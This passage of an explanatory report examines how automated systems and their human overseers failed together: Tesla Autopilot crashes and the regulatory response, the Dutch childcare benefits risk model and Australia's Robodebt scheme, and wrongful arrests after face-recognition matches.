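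The car's records show that Autosteer had turned left at what appears to be the same place on 27 February and 19 March, and that Huang steered back within two seconds both times. After the second near miss, he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Four days later, he drove through the same interchange with a strategy game open on his phone. His case supports Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experience does not reliably eliminate overreliance, since few drivers could have known this hazard better.

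The road also had a latent condition, a damaged crash cushion. The cushion, which folds up to absorb an impact, shielded the end of the barrier, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier. The highway patrol failed to report the damage, and the state's road department did not replace the cushion until three days after Huang's death. The driver in the earlier crash had hit the working cushion at more than 75 mph and survived. The NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have survived too if the cushion had been working.

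### What the NTSB asked for

After Williston, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way to sense whether the driver was paying attention. It also asked NHTSA to check that manufacturers had built in such restrictions. The other five replied with plans. Tesla sent no official reply, and NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no plans for such checks and would act if it found a pattern of defects.

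Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads with an attentive driver. The road at Delray Beach was not limited-access, with 34 side roads and driveways within five miles, but Autopilot worked on almost any road where it could detect lane markings. A software restriction would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot there, whether they knew the rule and broke it (a violation in Reason's sense) or didn't know it (a mistake).

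Tesla told the NTSB that design limits of this kind do not apply to Level 2 systems, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This fits the idea of Level 2, in which the driver is responsible for everything. But the driver was the part of the system that had failed at Williston. The car could have helped determine this environment, since it already used satellite positioning and map data to identify the type of road.

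The NTSB published its findings on Delray Beach and Mountain View in early 2020. Its chairman called Delray Beach the third fatal crash to combine a driver's overreliance on Autopilot with the system's design, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020). The NTSB repeated both earlier recommendations to Tesla and classed the company's response as unacceptable. It also asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot for safety defects and to develop and then require standards for monitoring drivers. It recommended that phone manufacturers lock distracting functions while a vehicle is moving, and that Apple, which had no policy on the subject, ban its staff from using phones while driving.

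The NTSB's list of causes grew with successive investigations. At Williston it cited the two drivers and, as a contributing factor, a design that let the car's driver disengage from driving. At Delray Beach it added Tesla's failure to restrict where Autopilot could be used and NHTSA's failure to check for such restrictions. At Mountain View it included Autopilot's steering in the probable cause, alongside Huang's distraction, though it had not listed the software's errors as a cause in Tempe.

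### How a car monitors its driver

For years Tesla judged whether drivers were paying attention by measuring torque, the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. If the car detected none for long enough, it showed a message, then sounded chimes, and finally slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Touching the wheel reset the sequence, and in Huang's car so did using the turn signal or pressing a button on the wheel.

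The steering-wheel check may warn an attentive driver with a light grip but not one who rests a heavy hand on the wheel while reading a message. According to InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars, drivers of older Teslas could wedge an orange into the wheel to imitate the pressure of a hand, until Tesla dealt with the trick in later models.

Tesla repeatedly shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel before the first warning. At the time of the Williston crash, it was between one and five minutes at speeds above 45 mph. By Huang's crash it was three minutes in his situation, and by Delray Beach it was about 25 seconds. None of these limits would have helped in a crash that developed in less than ten seconds. European rules required a warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla said its cars there complied, so it could have set a shorter limit in America. Even 15 seconds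 would have been too long to help at Delray Beach.

A camera facing the driver monitors attention better than a torque sensor in the steering wheel because driving is mainly a visual task. It can detect a driver looking down at a phone, which the sensor can't. Cadillac's 2018 CT6 used an infrared camera to track the position of the driver's head, and Tesla began monitoring drivers with its cabin camera in 2021. But a camera only measures where the face or eyes point, so a driver who stares ahead while thinking about work can still seem attentive. It also doesn't work if something covers the lens, and some older Teslas have no cabin camera.

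### The name

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) criticises the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. Other manufacturers mostly chose names containing words such as "assist" or "team". Tesla sold its more advanced product as "Full Self-Driving" and later added "(Supervised)", after experts and regulators complained that the name was misleading (Condon, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

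Nobody has measured how many crashes the product names caused, and the evidence from individual cases is mixed. Huang probably did not take the name "Autopilot" literally, since he watched videos about the system in his spare time and his wife remembered somebody telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. The manual for his model contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. But a driver who reads a warning once sees the product name every day and makes many trips on which nothing goes wrong, both of which can weaken the warning's effect.

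The steering design may have encouraged the same attitude. NHTSA found that when a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The competing systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Tesla drivers who wanted to stay involved therefore had to keep turning Autosteer back on.

### The investigation that ended in a recall

NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after Williston and closed the case without identifying a pattern of defects, though it added that this did not prove there were none. In 2021 it opened a new investigation because Teslas were hitting emergency vehicles. It closed that investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

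| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left its lane | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside | 489 | 16 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA set aside 489 of the 956 crashes. These included 165 in which another vehicle was at fault, 131 with too little information, 81 that were unrelated or in which Autopilot was not fully engaged, and 75 that involved a test version of Full Self-Driving. It would therefore be wrong to blame Autopilot for all 956. The remaining 467 crashes involved 14 deaths, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

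For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and at least ten seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 crashes with usable data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Earlier NHTSA research, cited by the NTSB, had found that drivers have less than three seconds to react in most crashes. In many Autopilot crashes, by contrast, the driver apparently had ample time to react but did not use it. Many of these drivers had also met Tesla's requirements for attention.

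NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were weak and its design encouraged them to trust it, which created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The agency called the resulting misuse foreseeable. In Reason's terms, the driver's inattention was the active failure and Tesla's design was the latent condition.

On 12 December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, covering every model in the United States with Autopilot. It sent the fix as a software update. Electrek (2024), another electric-car news site, reports that Tesla did not accept NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring but agreed to add warnings.

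NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes in Tesla's update. The update made the warning text larger on some models, monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on, and applied stricter checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. It suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added an optional setting that turned off cruise control too when the driver overrode the steering, so the car slowed noticeably. None of the changes confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, a restriction the NTSB had recommended since 2017.

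NHTSA doubted the remedy within months and opened a new inquiry. The optional setting was off by default on recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving. In Fortune (2024), Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety researcher, interpreted NHTSA as asking how Tesla could call a feature a remedy if it stayed off until drivers enabled it. In NHTSA's tests with the cabin camera covered, the update made no difference to when warnings began. That is a serious weakness for cars with a blocked camera or no camera, but the tests provide little evidence about other cars.

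NHTSA also counted 20 crashes of the same three types in cars that already had the update. The update did not end these crashes, but it may have reduced them. The 20 occurred in less than five months, whereas there were 216 in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. However, the count of 20 was preliminary, and not every car received the update at once.

### The Benavides verdict

A jury considered the same division of responsibility in 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

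McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. McGee accepted responsibility but testified that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged this trust and had let Autopilot operate on a road it was not designed for.

On 1 August 2025 the federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

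The jury's percentages are a moral and legal judgment, not a measurement. But the jury did reject the argument that a driver's obvious error relieves the designer of all responsibility.

### Tesla's statistics

Apart from citing the driver's duty to pay attention, Tesla defends its systems mainly by arguing that they make driving safer. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 993,000 miles driven without it. If these figures are taken at face value, Autopilot cut the crash rate by more than 80%.

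The comparison can't support that conclusion. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile with or without it, while the miles driven without it include far more city streets. The figures also measure the driver and Autopilot together, so every crash that an alert driver prevented by taking over counts in Autopilot's favor.

Tesla's crash counts are also incomplete. NHTSA found that the wireless data Tesla received mainly covered crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags inflate in 18% of the crashes that American police record. A car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. These gaps affect both of Tesla's figures, so they do not necessarily favour Autopilot, although a high-speed crash is presumably more likely to destroy an antenna.

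NHTSA counted hundreds of crashes that an attentive driver could probably have avoided or made less severe, but its counts don't show how many crashes the same drivers would have had without Autopilot. Autopilot could make driving safer on average, as Tesla says, and still have a design that caused avoidable deaths, as NHTSA says. A fair test would compare similar cars and drivers on the same roads, with and without Autopilot.

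### Fog and stopped cars

By 2026 the concern had shifted from Autopilot to Full Self-Driving. That spring NHTSA upgraded a 2024 investigation to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, the stage that can lead to a recall. According to Condon, the investigation concerned crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. This makes the old problem harder, because drivers have to notice that the cameras' view is inadequate when their own view is poor too. A second investigation, opened in 2025, covered 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws.

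*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how Electrek matched two crashes that killed Tesla drivers in October 2025 to Tesla's reports to NHTSA. On 6 October, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida freeway, where one truck knocked it into another. On 31 October, a second Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup ran into the back of it.

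Tesla's reports list a driver-assistance system as engaged in both cars, but this means only that it was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there, or the driver may have stopped the car. Or a driver may have fallen asleep or become ill, and the car may have stopped in its lane, as Tesla designed it to do when nobody responds. In that case, the deaths would be an unintended result of a safety feature. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because Tesla had the description of each crash and the software version blacked out as confidential business information.

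### Katy, Texas, 2026

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was in the front room. The driver, Michael Butler, 44, told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash* (Campbell, 2026) notes that local authorities also reported at first that driver assistance had been on.

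Tesla disputed this account within days. In a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that Butler had pressed the accelerator all the way down and was still pressing it after the crash. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report of 15 July, confirmed that he had pressed the pedal to 100%, overriding Full Self-Driving, which he had engaged earlier. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Prosecutors had by then charged him with manslaughter, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

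The first reports were therefore right that the system was on but wrong about the cause. A system can be "engaged" while the driver controls the speed with a pedal. A similar confusion followed a fatal crash near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, when police said that nobody had been at the wheel. NTSB (2021) tests at the site showed that cruise control would work there but Autosteer would not. Investigators later established that the owner had been driving drunk and too fast.

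The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Katy crash. The pedal data do not show why Butler pressed the accelerator so hard. He could have done it deliberately, by mistake or while unconscious. McGee had also overridden his car's cruise control with the accelerator, and a jury still held Tesla partly responsible. However, McGee was reaching for a phone at the time, and Autosteer was still steering.

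Tesla's first account of a crash can also mislead. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla said it could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention, according to The Nation's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. Huang was distracted, but the NTSB's investigation later established that Autopilot had steered him towards the barrier.

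## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt

These two disasters unfolded over years and reached people by letter, unlike the car crashes, which took seconds and each involved one driver with some control over the outcome. In the Netherlands, the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded sums that many could not pay. In Australia, a scheme nicknamed Robodebt charged hundreds of thousands of people with welfare debts that they often did not owe. The Dutch office used a model that learned from examples, while the Australian scheme relied on simple division.

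### A benefit paid in advance

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96% of the cost for low-income households and about a third for high-income households, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The state pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so parents may have to return some of the money.

Paying benefits before checking claims makes fraud easier. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept the money. Politicians had wanted tougher checks since 2011, and this case added to the pressure. In 2013 the tax authority's benefits office, Toeslagen, started using a risk classification model to select individual applications for checking. In the same year the tax authority set up a team called CAF to investigate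 organised fraud, often at childcare agencies. The model and the team selected their targets in different ways, though accounts of the scandal often treat them as one system.

### How the model scored an application

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and published its findings in 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Staff trained the model on past applications that the office considered correct or incorrect. It produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Once a month, before making payments, the office ran new applications and changes through the scorecard. Each received a risk score between 0 and 1, which was higher the more it resembled past incorrect applications. In principle, caseworkers checked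 every application above 0.8, plus the next highest if they had time. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The May 2018 scorecard gave 8 points to applicants who were Dutch or whose nationality was missing, and minus 1 to everyone else. More points presumably meant less risk, because the head of the benefits office told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk score. She said that not being Dutch was never enough by itself to produce a high score. The model counted people with dual nationality as Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

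A foreign parent must live in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit, so nationality is legally relevant. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It used foreign nationality as a general sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. The office dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications.

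Another indicator had a similar effect. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office's own documents describe as a way to tell how long someone had lived in the country. In *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a 2022 analysis, the finance ministry compared the parents whom the model selected with all recipients of childcare benefit:

| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
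| --- | --- | --- |
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Applicant's average annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

The ministry pointed out that poorer families receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. This explains part of the pattern. The ministry could not calculate how much any single indicator contributed, because the weights kept changing and the indicators affected one another.

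### What the caseworker saw

A caseworker, not the model, decided whether someone was entitled to the benefit, but could not see which indicators had produced the model's score. The office withheld payment on a new application until the check was finished, but kept paying the old amount while it checked a change to an existing one.

A government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined 600 childcare applications that the model had selected, deliberately spread across different outcomes. Caseworkers had written to the parent asking for documents in 448 cases. In 221 of these, the parent did not reply or sent an incomplete reply, and caseworkers sent a reminder in only 71 of those 221. Without a reminder, the next step was to reduce or stop the benefit.

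Caseworkers did not know why the model had picked a family. Amnesty International found that parents who asked what was wrong with their paperwork often got no answer, so they did not know what the caseworkers wanted from them.

Across childcare and rent benefits, caseworkers reduced or stopped 60 to 70% of the selected applications. That rate partly reflects whether people answered letters, not only whether their applications were incorrect. If the office then used those cases as examples of incorrect applications, the model may have learned to select people who struggle with official letters. The published documents do not show whether this happened. Caseworkers do not seem to have automatically accepted the model's choices, since they left at least 30% of the selected applications unreduced.

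### How a small error became a large debt

The repayment rule did the most damage. The office could reclaim the whole benefit and stop all future payments if the childcare contract was missing a signature, or if a parent had paid part of their own contribution late or not at all.

Suppose a single parent has childcare costs of €20,000 a year and qualifies for the 96% rate. The state pays €19,200, and the parent owes the childcare centre the other €800 but pays only €700. The office can demand back the full €19,200 over that €100 shortfall. A high-income parent with the same costs and shortfall would owe about €6,700, because the state had paid only a third of the bill. The rule was therefore harshest on the families with the least money.

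If a caseworker had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the office automatically treated the debt as a sign of deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking whether this was true. The office used the threshold to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster, and these parents had to pay the full sum at once. Amnesty International describes families who lost their homes or went bankrupt, and couples who divorced under the strain.

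The office also had a financial reason to be strict, because it had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. Every euro it reclaimed therefore counted as a success, even if the parent had done nothing wrong. In Reason's terms, the repayment rule and this target were latent conditions, and they would have been dangerous however the office chose whom to check.

### Families caught by the fraud team

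CAF investigations usually began with a tip from the police, the health service or another part of the tax authority. A tip might concern a childminder whose recorded hours were inconsistent, or several accounts accessed from one internet address. Staff then collected the records of everyone connected with the tip, including their nationality and any second nationality, and met every two weeks to decide what to do next.

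In January 2014, the benefits office retrieved the records of all 6,047 people with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for childcare benefit. Tax inspectors had found 120 to 150 people with false deductions for charitable gifts on tax returns filed from an address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, could not establish why a tip about at most 150 people led to a search of thousands. The office's own review found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The tax authority stated that it took no further action against the group, but investigators could not confirm this. A month after the first search, the office ran a similar one on 363 Bulgarian applicants.

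Officials wrote the queries for the nationality searches and chose the groups. The main reason to treat these searches separately from the model is that a report on the model alone would miss some of the clearest discrimination in the scandal.

### How much the model mattered

Between 2013 and 2019, the model selected about 93,000 applications from just over 80,000 people. About 26,000 of the applications were for childcare benefit and the rest were for rent benefit. By the time of the 2024 study, the government had recognised about 5,500 of the applicants (roughly 7%) as victims of the scandal.

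By mid-2021, 19,000 parents had already received at least €30,000 in compensation. Even if all 5,500 were among them, the model had selected fewer than a third of these parents, so most recognised victims came to the office's attention in some other way. The figure of 5,500 could understate the harm, because the compensation is for parents accused over childcare benefit, while most of the model's selections concerned rent benefit. It is also not evidence that the model's selection harmed the 5,500, since some may have had trouble with the office for other reasons.

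*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* also tested whether caseworkers treated people more harshly when the model had picked them. It compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign of harsher treatment. Caseworkers telephoned slightly more often in the model's cases. The evidence is useful but limited, because the benefits office's own staff reviewed the files, although two outside professors validated the design and results, and because the comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. The study also compared only what happened after selection. A single mother who had recently arrived in the country was much more likely to be selected, so she was still worse off even if caseworkers then treated her the same as everyone else.

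The model and the fraud team were not completely separate either. The tax authority told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the model did not choose CAF cases, though investigators sometimes looked up its scores. The ministry's 2022 analysis showed that staff also added the scores to the assessments of a screening team that helped decide whether to open a CAF investigation. The accounting firm PwC concluded in 2023 that sharing the scores with other bodies had not directly led to cuts, which does not rule out an indirect effect.

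The model seems to have strongly affected who was checked but had little or no effect on how badly the check went. Without it, the office would still have ruined families, but probably a different mix of them. Amnesty International called the model's use racial profiling and described it as a "small but important" part of the scandal. The legal analysis *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) likewise warns that the scandal was much broader than the algorithm.

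### Inquiries, fines and compensation

Four public advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could push people into serious debt, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's harsh treatment of 232 families. A parliamentary committee did not publish its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, until 17 December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

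The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In April 2022 it imposed a further fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that extended well beyond childcare benefit (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

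A second parliamentary inquiry, by the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, investigated how this could have happened. Its February 2024 report concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law. The courts and parliament did not use the model, so any explanation that starts with software must also account for their failures.

The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) shows that by 2026 the government had assessed nearly all the claims. It was also settling claims for further damage, which parents can file through a government website or by telling their story to a foundation called SGH. Parents who use the website can get an offer within a month. SGH takes about three times as long, and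 four in five parents choose it. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH was settling about 300 claims a month in September and needed to settle at least 675 a month for the government to meet its target of making every offer by the end of 2027.

The flat €30,000 compensation was another all-or-nothing rule, though this one favoured the parents. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that at least 20,000 parents received compensation although they were not victims, according to officials and others who spoke to the newspaper NRC. The ministry did not explicitly deny this but said that it could not give a number without reviewing every file. It does not plan to reclaim any money. NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal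 warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

The children's claims are still open. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, and members of parliament raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). The government had promised to review every case in which authorities had taken affected families' children into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review was not going ahead for now.

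### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover overpaid welfare from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Welfare entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered a whole year, so the department divided the annual figure equally among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

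Suppose, using simplified rates, that an unemployed person can receive A$500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above A$150. Someone works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight without claiming benefits, then loses the job and claims them for the other half. They report everything correctly.

| For each of the 13 fortnights on benefits | Actual | Averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
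| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$425 |
| Entitlement | A$500 | A$75 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

The annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The formula therefore counts A$1,000 of income in each fortnight when the person had no work. Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,525, or 85% of the benefit the person received and was fully entitled to. Averaging works for people with steady pay, but people who need unemployment benefit for part of a year rarely have it.

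The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of almost A$2,000 each, and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). The later Albanese Government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in its *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Robodebt used a formula that did not learn, so it was closer to a calculator than to an AI system. Yet it reached many more people than the Dutch model's childcare checks. The authority an organisation gives to a program's output can matter more than the program's sophistication. The Dutch model was used to choose which files a caseworker would open, while the Australian formula could supply the debt itself.

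### The legal advice

Lawyers had spotted the problem before Robodebt started. The Department of Human Services set out the scheme in a June 2014 minute that did not mention any legal obstacle. In November 2014, lawyers for the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the proposed averaging did not fit the legislation, according to LSJ, a lawyers' association journal. SBS's *Legal advice showed the robodebt scheme needed changes to proceed* reports that the inquiry later heard this advice was not passed on.

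Some officials had doubts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Her director agreed but felt he had no time to stop.

Public criticism was fierce by the end of 2016, but the government kept using income averaging until November 2019 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). In September 2017, the legal team at Social Services asked for new advice to justify the practice while others were questioning whether it was lawful, according to *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023). The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019.

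The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that the departments' use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful, and that their in-house lawyers were "compromised". Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). The anti-corruption commission investigated, without public hearings, six people whom the inquiry had referred to it. It published its report in March 2026 (NACC, 2026).

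In Reason's terms, Robodebt began as a rule-based mistake, because officials applied a rule to people it did not fit. Continuing it despite knowing of the 2014 advice looks more like a violation.

### A wrong policy or a wrong model

Reviewers can find an error in a model by comparing its output with the facts, for example by checking whether high-scoring applications contain more errors than a random sample. This test can miss a mistake in policy, which reviewers can find only by asking whether the consequences would be acceptable if the output were correct.

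Even if the Dutch model had flagged only parents whose paperwork was incomplete, the office would still have reclaimed €19,200 over a missing €100. Robodebt's computers always calculated the averages correctly, but the scheme wrongly treated an average as proof of what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight.

The nationality indicator shows that accuracy is not enough, even when the problem lies in the model. According to the office, the indicator helped to predict incorrect applications until 2018, so a test of accuracy would have kept it in, and staff did keep it until it lost its predictive value. Using it was wrong because it violated the law against discrimination. Simple rules can also discriminate without any machine learning. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how the Dutch student finance agency used a simple set of fixed rules between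 2012 and 2023 to decide which students' grants to check, and how these rules contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European background.

The finance ministry's 2022 analysis recommends better records, random samples, and regular contact between the people who build a model and the caseworkers who use it. These measures would probably have exposed the skewed selection years earlier, but they would not have changed what a parent owed for a missing signature. That changed only at the end of 2019, when the benefits office stopped applying the repayment rules so strictly.

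## Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

Police face recognition software, like the Dutch risk model, only suggests whom to investigate, and a person decides what to do next. In January 2020, one such suggestion led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a security camera filmed a man stealing watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Face recognition software flagged Robert Williams's driver's licence photo as a likely match, according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case* (2024). Police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in a crowded, dirty cell (Open Casebook, *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*).

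The psychologist Ryan Fitzgerald's presentation *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (2026) notes that the video still was of low quality and that Williams's photo came from an expired licence. The state's software returned hundreds of possible matches, and Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, picked Williams. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her testimony that she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips.

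Police then put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security guard, who chose him. The guard had never seen the theft, so the choice could not have come from memory. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant. Williams, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sued, alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). Detroit settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

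| Step | What happened | Check that could have caught the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image | The still was of low quality | Refuse to search with it |
| Database photo | It came from an expired licence | Compare the still with a recent photo |
| Choice of candidate | An examiner picked Williams from hundreds | Have a second examiner choose without knowing the first choice |
| Line-up | The guard had not seen the theft | Look for evidence unrelated to his face, such as where he was that day |
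| Warrant | The detective allegedly left facts out | Tell the magistrate how police found Williams |

Reason's layers protect people only if their holes are in different places, so these defences were weaker than they looked on paper. Three of them failed because of the same resemblance. The software selected Williams because he looked like the thief, and the examiner and the guard then each confirmed that he did. The state police told The Washington Post that they rely on investigators to corroborate their leads, so a mistake by the examiner would matter less only if the detective did more to check the lead.

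### Why a search nearly always finds somebody

NACDL's *Facial Recognition Primer*, written for defence lawyers, explains how a face recognition program searches for a match. The program finds the face in the police image (the "probe"), turns it into a mathematical description called a template, and compares that with the template of every photo in the database. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The program then lists the photos with the highest scores, or every photo that scores above a threshold.

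If the culprit's photo isn't in the database, the top result is the innocent person whose face the software rates as most similar to the culprit's, and the analyst may pick someone anyway, as the Columbia law journal article *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?* points out.

The size of the database makes this worse. The false match rate, *f*, is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. In a database of *N* innocent people, a search produces on average *N* × *f* false matches:

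| False match rate | 250,000 photos | 10 million photos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.25 | 10 |

The smaller database is about the size of the mug shot collection that St. Louis police search. The lowest rate is realistic for good images. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern software can go below one false match in a million while missing fewer than 1% of true matches. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. At a rate of one in a million, this is about 22% for the smaller database and over 99.9% for the larger.

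Suppose there is an even chance that the culprit is among the 10 million, and that the software finds him 99% of the time if he is. A search then returns ten innocent people on average, and the culprit about half the time, so only about one name in 21 is right. The ranking helps, because with a clear image the culprit will usually come first if he is there. But if he is absent, whoever comes first is innocent, and the detective can't tell from the list whether the culprit is among the 10 million. The calculation also assumes good photos, and police often have a blurred frame from a surveillance camera.

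### What a human reviewer adds

Edakoth and colleagues tested how well people catch these errors. They showed 801 untrained volunteers twelve pairs of faces each. Nine pairs were false matches from commercial software, and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that appeared only at loose settings, but 21% of those that still appeared at strict settings, which remove the easy errors and leave pairs of people who look alike.

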